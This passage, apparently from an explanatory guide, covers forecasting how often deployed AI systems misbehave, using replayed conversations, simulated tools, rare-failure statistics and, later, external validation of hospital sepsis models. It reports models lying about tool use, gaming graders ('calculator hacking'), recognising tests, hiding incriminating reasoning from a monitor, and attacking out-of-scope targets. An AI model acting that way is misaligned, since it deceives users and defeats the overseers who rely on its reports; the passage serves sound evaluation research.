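The correlation is less impressive than it looks because the rates range from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000, and any method that can distinguish rare problems from common ones will produce a high correlation. Calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

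This is why the study found no overall gain over the previous model's rates. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered. It predicted the new rate more closely than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in only 3 of the other 9. However, nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much, and using the old rate means predicting no change, which is bound to look bad in the categories that changed.

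A developer can see only where the forecast departs from the old rate. In six categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's rate by a factor of about two or more:

| Rate per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 live | Forecast | GPT-5.4 live | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Forecast |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Forecast |
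| Stating that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | Forecast |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | Old rate |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Old rate |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Old rate |

The forecast that lying about tools would triple was a success, since neither of the simpler methods could have produced it, and the hard prompts don't cover that category at all. The worst failure was *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation forecast that the problem would nearly disappear, but its rate tripled, which made the forecast too low by a factor of 21. Without this error, the simulation would have scored nearly as well overall as the old rates.

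### Old conversations or an unfaithful replay

A forecast can fail because people write different things to the new model, or because the simulation runs the model differently from the live product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own live conversations through GPT-5.4 after its release. In terms of ratios:

r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [ r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) ]

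The left side is the full error. In the first bracket, the model and the conversations are the same, so any difference must come from the replay environment or from chance. In the second bracket, the model and the environment are the same, so the difference comes from using old conversations.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment accounted for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was a different software pipeline for generating the replies, which they have since replaced. The environment error and the remaining error can also have opposite signs and partly cancel, so a forecast may be accurate by luck.

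This is mostly good news, because engineers can make a replay more faithful but can't collect conversations that haven't happened yet. But the result comes from releases a few months apart that people used in similar ways. A model with a major new ability could attract quite different requests, and Williams and colleagues warn against applying their results to that case.

In a typical category, the rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation.

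A developer doesn't have to wait for the release to measure the environment error, since it can replay the current model on the current model's own conversations. Suppose the shop's live assistant misstates the refund policy in 2% of its replies, but in only 1% of replies when the shop replays the same conversations. The replay is missing half of the problem. If the new version misstates the policy in 1.5% of replayed conversations, the better forecast is 3%:

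forecast = r(new → old) × r(old) / r(old → old) = 1.5% × 2% / 1% = 3%

The correction assumes that the replay distorts both versions by the same factor. In its July safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave a median environment error of 1.5 for this kind of check on GPT-5.5. It also based its predictions for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, on the difference between two simulations. One prediction was that Sol would make about 30% fewer false claims to have completed work.

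The last of the five steps can easily fail. The same document reports that OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the pipeline so much since making them. A team that wants a track record for its forecasts should keep a working copy of the old graders and replay software until it has checked those forecasts against the results.

### Finding misbehaviour that nobody was tracking

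Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later replayed older conversations through that model, their automated audit found the behaviour, so running the audit before release would have revealed it. A fixed set of tests would probably have missed it, because nobody had thought to write a test for it.

It is also the only example, since the researchers know of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT over the period. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so detecting it was a rather easy test of the audit.

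For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new misbehaviour would occur in more than about 2.9 per 100,000 live replies. It chose that limit by assuming that the audit catches any behaviour that appears at least ten times. Among 700,000 replies, a behaviour at the limit would appear 20 times on average, with at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new, which fits the prediction, but the calculation depends on that assumption about the audit. OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, which need other methods.

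### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. It matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will get a safety score that doesn't hold in deployment. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already had some influence on the results of tests that judge a model's alignment by its behaviour.

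Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They showed a fresh copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from ordinary use or from a test. They also searched the model's *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes before it answers) for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for *metagaming* (reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it).

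| | Live | Simulated | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Says that its alignment is under test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The range in the second row covers only tests of alignment, since the model never made such statements in tests of coding or maths.

The model easily spotted the conventional tests. Its reasoning suggests that it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to write a file called solution.py. Many of the live conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

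Small flaws in the measurement can't explain the gap between 5% and 99%. But the simulation had an advantage because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, so nothing in the earlier replies would have looked foreign to it. A new model continues conversations that its predecessor began, and might notice that it wouldn't have written its predecessor's replies. The experiment also didn't show the model a live and a simulated chat side by side and ask which was real.

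### Simulating tools for coding agents

A chat reply often depends only on the conversation, but an agent's work also depends on the state of other systems. If a shop replays a customer's October question in December, the order lookup will show that the parcel has arrived, and the assistant will face a different problem. A coding agent can make hundreds of calls to other systems in one task. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would make the test realistic, but the model could then cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, such as deleting data or leaking a password.

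Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to invent each tool's response. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the coding agent Codex when it ran on GPT-5.4. They used only tasks for which they could recover the code as it stood at the time. The model that simulated the tools had four aids:

- the original record of the task, so that an identical call could get an identical response, including any failures
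- a copy of the code from that moment, in an isolated container where it could run commands
- a searchable collection of real tool calls and responses from other tasks
- read-only access to network services

To test how realistic the simulation was, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the shared beginning of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one half the time. GPT-5.4 picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had no aids and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four aids.

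That is close to perfect by this measure, but a more capable judge might notice more. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol itself as the judge, the simulated ending won 42% of the time, so the judge was right in 58% of cases. A convincing ending doesn't guarantee an accurate rate of misbehaviour, so the researchers checked the rates separately by replaying GPT-5.4's tasks through GPT-5.4. The simulated rates matched the real ones roughly within the margin of error.

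OpenAI has used this kind of simulation for later models. The simulation predicted that seriously unwanted actions would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real use by OpenAI's staff then found an increase of similar size. This confirms the predicted direction, but OpenAI published no rates that would allow a closer check.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger test, in which Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A judge flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. That is a 53% reduction, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 69% if the flags are independent. However, Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol did.

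One reason to be careful with the 53% is that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI argues that the original traffic is a poor comparison because it came from a mixture of models. Astra's awareness rate on its own live tasks would be a better one. OpenAI also found almost identical rates of metagaming in production and in simulation. When it dropped every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. This supports the result, but dropping those tasks can't remove cases in which a model recognised the test without writing so.

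The other reason is that the judge looks for misbehaviour in the chain of thought, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from the judge missing more misbehaviour. This probably matters little for drastic actions such as deleting data, because the action itself is visible. It matters more for deception and concealed uncertainty, where the evidence is often in the reasoning.

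The system card also summarises separate tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in a less convincing simulation, using invented cybersecurity exercises and simulated tools. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies. It also attacked simulated targets outside the scope of its task. The institute doesn't yet know whether Astra would have attacked them if it had believed they were real.

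### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers don't have access to a developer's logs, so they need another source of conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 in WildChat, a public chat collection, through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the resulting forecasts with live rates. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. A WildChat forecast of 10 per 100,000 would typically correspond to a live rate of about 4 or 24 per 100,000.

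That is good enough to separate rare problems from common ones, but often too coarse to compare two models. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. They found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the live rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about its live rate, although users had those conversations with much older models.

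The method was least accurate for behaviour related to agents and tools, such as claiming to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for the six categories of this kind as for the rest. A few extreme cases probably dominate that figure, because the average error they report for all eight misalignment categories, including those six, is only 3.6. Larger errors in the six categories are to be expected, because WildChat contains almost no long tasks that use tools. In about two-thirds of the sampled conversations, the user wrote no more than twice, and 3% were only a greeting.

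Outsiders also can't usually see a model's chain of thought. When the judge couldn't see it either, the average forecast error for the misalignment categories rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it about tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Anyone can use WildChat, so it allows comparisons between developers. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to classify whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two methods ranked those 11 models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

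This agreement is surprising, since WildChat is mostly everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Everyday failures may predict how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on everyday failures, such as hallucination and poor judgment about what to refuse. If the second explanation is right, the agreement provides little evidence about dangerous behaviour.

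The researchers also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the analysis with o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out such a bias. No one has checked the ranking against live rates from the other three companies, as the researchers did for OpenAI's models.

### Customers who can't react, and graders that don't change

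A replay stops after one reply. If the shop's new assistant asks for an order number where the old one guessed, the replay can't show whether the customer finds the number or gives up. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

Their split of the error roughly indicates how much this matters. GPT-5.4's live conversations contain its own earlier replies and people's reactions to them, while the older conversations contain GPT-5.2's replies and the reactions to those. Any effect of this difference on the next reply is therefore part of the error from using old conversations, which was at most a factor of about 2.5. An error of that size is tolerable when successive models are alike. The error could be much larger for a shop that replaces a menu-driven chatbot with one that holds a real conversation, because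 hardly any of the old messages would resemble what customers type to the new one.

The check after release uses the same graders as the forecast, so it can't detect grading errors that affect both equally. If a grader catches only half of the replies in which a model lies about a tool, it will halve both the forecast and the measured live rate, and the forecast can look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. The published comparisons show how well the simulation predicts the results from GPT-5 graders. To estimate the true rate, people have to grade a random sample of the replies, as with any LLM judge.

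OpenAI also designed the method, wrote the graders, chose the alternatives to compare it with, and holds the data. Registering the forecasts in advance limits how far those choices could have shaped the result, and the company published findings that count against its method. Still, no independent replication appears to have come out by early October 2026. Outside researchers can replay WildChat through any model they can query, but they can't compare the results with live rates unless a developer shares them.

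The shop doesn't have this problem because it owns both the old conversations and the new ones. Before release, it can replay 500 recent conversations through the new version and have reviewers use the order records to grade the replies. A month later, the reviewers can grade 500 live replies the same way. These samples are large enough to show whether the shop's replays predict its assistant's accuracy to within a few percentage points.

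## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

A sample of 500 graded conversations can show whether the shop's assistant answers correctly about 83% of the time, but it is far too small to measure the rate of a failure such as showing one customer another's address. Such a failure might happen once in 100,000 conversations and still do more harm than hundreds of wrong answers about returns.

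### What a sample without failures can rule out

Suppose reviewers grade n independent conversations and find no such leak. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers find no leaks in n conversations, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate p is about 3/n. This *rule of three* comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, since ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. A single leak would raise the limit to about 4.7/n. With no leaks in 500 conversations, the upper limit is 0.6%, which would allow 600 leaks in 100,000 conversations. To show that leaks are rarer than 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to grade 300,000 conversations without finding one, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

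The limit holds only if the conversations are independent. If the 500 conversations came from 100 customers, and a fault in a customer's account affects either all of that customer's conversations or none, the limit is closer to 3/100.

An LLM judge can read far more conversations than people can, but it will miss some leaks. If it catches 80% of them and people check everything it flags, the limit becomes 3/(0.8n), or about 3.8/n. The 80% is hard to establish when hardly any leaks have been observed.

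No judge can find a failure that isn't in the sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of 1 million is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a failure occurs in 1 of every 10 million conversations, a developer who tests a random sample of one million has more than a 90% chance of seeing no failures. The rule of three would then give a 95% upper confidence limit of 3 in a million, thirty times the true rate. A product with a billion conversations would have about 100 of these failures.

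### Oversampling risky conversations

If a team has some idea where failures occur, it can grade more conversations there and weight the results back to the deployment mix. Suppose a large retailer has logs of 10 million conversations, and 1 in 100,000 contains a leak. A filter flags conversations that mention addresses or a second account. It flags 1% of traffic, and that 1% contains 80% of the leaks. The retailer grades 20,000 conversations, half of them flagged:

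| | Share of traffic | Leak rate | Graded | Expected leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1% | 1 in 1,250 | 10,000 | 8 |
| Not flagged | 99% | about 1 in 500,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 |

A uniform sample of 20,000 would contain 0.2 leaks on average, so it would probably contain none. If the retailer finds eight flagged leaks and no others, its weighted estimate is:

1% × 8/10,000 + 99% × 0/10,000 = 0.8 per 100,000

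That is close to the true rate of 1 per 100,000, but the retailer can't know this. By the rule of three, the leak rate in unflagged traffic could be as high as 3 in 10,000. Nearly all traffic is unflagged, so the overall rate could be about 30 per 100,000, thirty times the true figure. The retailer can still use the eight leaks to set a lower limit on the overall rate, because flagged traffic alone contributes at least 0.3 per 100,000.

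A uniform sample with no leaks would have given a tighter upper limit, 15 per 100,000, because it would have included almost twice as many unflagged conversations. Oversampling gives the engineers eight real leaks to study and a fair estimate of the rate in flagged traffic. But any claim the retailer makes about the overall rate also depends on how many leaks the filter misses. Lowering the limit for unflagged traffic to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 unflagged conversations without a leak.

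An easier check uses leaks found in other ways, such as through complaints. If the filter flagged 24 of 30 such leaks, it catches about 80%, with a 95% interval of 61% to 92%. Dividing 0.8 per 100,000 by 80% gives an overall rate of 1 per 100,000. This assumes that the filter catches unnoticed leaks as often as it catches leaks that people complained about, which is probably optimistic.

Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling of this kind for future deployment simulations, although it can't find failures that old conversations don't trigger.

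### Dangerous traffic in tests of self-driving cars

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues oversampled dangerous situations to estimate how often a self-driving system crashes. They built a simulation in which the surrounding vehicles behave as they do in records of real driving. Then they trained a neural network to choose when to make a nearby vehicle more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The other vehicles keep driving normally.

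Each crash then gets an importance weight based on the whole sequence of manoeuvres:

weight = Π P(u_k | s_k) / q(u_k | s_k)

Here s_k is the traffic situation at moment k, u_k is what the surrounding vehicles do, P is their ordinary behaviour and q is their behaviour in the test. If drivers cut in at 1 in 10,000 such moments in ordinary traffic and 1 in 10 in the test, a crash after a cut-in that is the only altered manoeuvre counts as 0.001 of a crash.

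In the basic experiment, the car drove 400 metres on a simulated two-lane highway in each test.

| | Ordinary traffic | Dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per test, unweighted | 0.000000158 | 0.00321 |
| Tests needed for a margin of 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

Feng and colleagues also ran about 234 million tests in ordinary traffic, so they could check their estimates. The unweighted crash rate was about 20,000 times too high, but the weighted rates, including those for separate types of crash, matched the rates in ordinary traffic to within the precision of the experiment.

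A real car also drove on two test tracks while its software reacted to virtual vehicles. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each. Nobody could run that many tests on a track to check the estimates, so the simulations are better evidence that the weighting works.

The tests must include every condition the estimate is meant to cover. The experiments varied the other vehicles and the road layout but not, for example, the weather, so the crash rates don't cover fog. Calculating the weights also requires a model of how likely each manoeuvre is in ordinary traffic. A support team has no comparable model of what customers will type, so it has to rely on filters and broad categories.

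### Rare replies to the same message

A failure can also be rare because the model only occasionally gives a bad reply to a given message. If the model's reply probabilities are available, evaluators can oversample bad replies and calculate exact weights. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) begins by showing how misleading a single reply can be. It tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the safety training. With one reply per request, generated by choosing the most likely next word or word fragment at each step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

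To avoid generating 10,000 replies every time, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They sampled replies from the unsafe version and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, so 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

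These probabilities apply to particular requests, not to a whole deployment. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is little help in predicting the probability when a customer words the same request differently.

### Extrapolating from the closest calls

Oversampling works by making failures happen during the evaluation, which may be dangerous if they are severe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure how close each test query comes to causing a failure and extrapolate from the closest calls. Their measure is the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a given query produces the behaviour each time the model answers it. They convert it to a score that spreads out small probabilities:

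ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, offers some support for this. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values of a random quantity follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel, gives a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed:

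ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Suppose the shop tests 1,000 messages, and the fitted line passes through the first two rows of this table. The other rows are forecasts.

| One message in | has a leak probability above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

The shop might see no leaks in its test, but it would expect the riskiest of 100,000 messages to cause a leak about 1.7% of the time. Even if each of 100,000 messages had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%.

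In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested four Claude models, all now old. For most forecasts, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, because that is quick to compute. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They compared the method with fitting a log-normal curve to all the test results. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of 10.

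| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight line did better than the log-normal curve throughout, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. For the highest probability, 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, so the average absolute error was still below 0.02. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

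In a smaller experiment that came closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a substance-specific keyword appeared anywhere in them. The forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time.

In all these experiments, the deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, whereas a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would extrapolate by a factor of a million. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, but attackers may change their queries once they see how a model responds.

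Later tests have had mixed results. Angell and colleagues report that extreme-value forecasts based on their estimates accurately predicted both average and worst-case harm on unseen queries. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method of Jones and colleagues on real WildChat prompts that the dataset marks as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts underestimated the worst case among another 2,050 by a factor of about 60, although they chose that example to illustrate a large error.

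They trace the error to three sources. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. If the true relation is curved, the forecast can be too high or too low. And if the test lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in deployment, the forecast will tend to be too low. Suppose the shop's assistant leaks addresses mainly when customers paste in a forwarded email, and none of the 1,000 test messages contains one. The line then describes only messages without forwarded emails. The unflagged conversations in the retailer's sample pose the same problem, but there the rule of three gives an upper limit.

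Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its worst cases follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, a version of this fine-tuning designed to change the model very little cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. They acknowledge that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, so a developer should also check the model with measures that the training didn't use.

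### What stress tests add

A *stress test* uses inputs that testers chose or wrote because they are likely to make the system fail. It can show that a failure is possible and give engineers failures to fix and examples for building a filter. It can also cover situations that no past customer has created, including attacks on a new feature. However, the failure rate on a stress test depends mainly on how hard the testers made the test.

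OpenAI's Challenging Prompts show how little such a rate reveals about ordinary use. The table uses figures that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4.

| Unsafe content | Failures on hard prompts | Live rate per 100,000 replies | Hard-prompt rate ÷ live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
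| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

No single factor would convert failure rates on the hard prompts into rates in live replies for all four categories. Sexual content had a much lower failure rate than violence on the hard prompts, but it was eight times as common as violence in live replies.

Automated searches for failures have the same limitation. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that these searches move toward prompts that cause failures without tracking how probable those prompts were. Their method, RareTrap, tracks probability by working in stages. It generates random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, makes small changes to them and discards any change that makes the result too mild. If each stage keeps the most severe tenth, four stages reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

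RareTrap needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of extremely long replies from models including GPT-5.4. But its prompts are strings of word fragments that a mathematical rule selects, and the estimates varied substantially with the rule. Eshra and colleagues say their figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

To turn a stress-test result into a deployment rate, the shop would need to know how often customers send such inputs. Suppose 9 of 100 tricks get the assistant to reveal an address. If one conversation in 50,000 contains a similar trick, and those tricks work equally well, the leak rate from them is about 2 in a million. If someone posts a working trick online, both the number of attempts and their success rate could rise within a day. The shop can fix the leaks exposed by the nine successful tricks before launch, even without knowing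 the rate.

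## Checking results with real users and at new sites

Most of the methods so far use data that a team already has to forecast how a system will perform in deployment. To check a forecast, the team can run the system at sites that weren't involved in its development, or give it to the people who will use it. Both take more effort than reweighting old results, but they can reveal differences that nobody thought to record.

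### Holding out whole sites and later periods

Suppose a developer has patient records from six hospitals. In a *random split*, the developer sets aside a random fifth of all the patients for testing, so every hospital has patients in both the training data and the test. The score then estimates how well the model will do on more patients from those six hospitals in the same period, but not how well it will do at a seventh hospital.

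Results on a random split can differ from results at a new site because a model learns patterns specific to the place its data came from. If one hospital sends its sickest patients to a particular ward and the ward's code appears in the records, the model will treat that code as a warning sign. This helps its score on a random split, because the test set includes patients from the same ward. At a new hospital, the same code might belong to day surgery, and the model would overestimate those patients' risk.

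In a *site hold-out*, the developer trains the model on five hospitals, tests it on the sixth, and repeats this until each hospital has been held out once. The developer also has to choose the model's inputs, settings and alert threshold without using data from the held-out hospital. If it tries 20 versions and keeps the one with the best held-out results, those results will overstate how well the model works at a new hospital, and it needs another hospital for the final test.

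In a *time hold-out*, developers train a model on earlier cases and test it on later ones. A random split can put December's cases in the training set and June's in the test set, which can hide the effect of a new laboratory test or refund policy. The shop doesn't train a model, but it faces the same problem. If staff rewrite the system prompt while reading September's conversations, they should test the new prompt on October's.

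Testing on data from a later period doesn't replace testing on data from new sites, or vice versa. A hospital that retrains a model on its own records mainly needs to test it on later records from the same hospital. A company that sells one unchanged model needs to test it at new sites, preferably on data collected after the model was developed.

### Predicting accuracy at a seventh site

Suppose a model's accuracy at six held-out sites is 84%, 81%, 88%, 76%, 85% and 78%. The mean is 82% and the standard deviation s is 4.5 points. With k = 6 sites, the multiplier t from Student's t distribution is 2.57, and there are two intervals to calculate:

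95% interval for the mean = 82 ± t × s / √k = about 77% to 87%

95% prediction interval for a new site = 82 ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k) = about 69% to 95%

The first interval covers the average accuracy over all sites like these six. A seventh hospital needs the second, because the model's accuracy there may differ from the average. If the hospital requires 75% accuracy, the same calculation gives about a one in ten chance that the model will fall short there, even though the whole interval for the mean is above 75%.

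With 30 sites and the same spread, the interval for the mean would shrink to about 80–84%, but the prediction interval would still run from about 73% to 91%, because studying more sites doesn't reduce the differences between them.

The calculation ignores sampling error within each site. If each accuracy came from 200 patients, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so the sites' true accuracies would differ less than the measured ones. Subtracting the variance due to chance gives a rough prediction interval of 72% to 92% for the seventh site's true accuracy. Both intervals also assume that the seventh site is drawn from the same population as the first six, so neither applies if the six are teaching hospitals and the seventh is a rural clinic.

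### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, developed a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Epic had used data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

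*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, meaning that the model would give a stay with sepsis a higher score than one without it about 80% of the time. At Michigan, the AUROC was 0.63. With the alert threshold at 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

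Epic replied that a higher threshold, which gives fewer false alarms, would be appropriate for doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and changing the threshold does not change the AUROC.

The Michigan test differed from Epic's in how it measured sepsis as well as where it was run. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to official definitions and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that was not clinically meaningful. The study doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from different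 patients and how much from the stricter measurement.

Results from other hospitals also varied. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 11 results for the first version of the model, ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The pooled estimate was 0.65, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.70. Applying the six-site calculation to the 11 results gives a prediction interval of about 0.50 to 0.79 for another hospital, so the model could be anywhere from no better than chance to nearly as good as Epic reported. Even this range may be too narrow, since nine of the results come from one study and the other two from the University of Michigan.

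Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it.

| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who develop sepsis |
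|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUROC was close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported. But the right threshold varied widely between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon, because sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth.

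These figures leave out some of the hardest cases. The model can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site.

### Silent trials

A hospital can test a model on its own patients before anyone relies on it by running a *silent trial*, in which the model runs on live cases but nobody treating the patients sees its output. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system.

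1. The team trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from January to May 2023.
2. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes. The system stored the scores without showing them to clinicians, and the team left the model unchanged.
3. Database queries then identified which of 198,494 encounters met each of three standard definitions of sepsis. The team checked the queries against 35 randomly chosen patient records.
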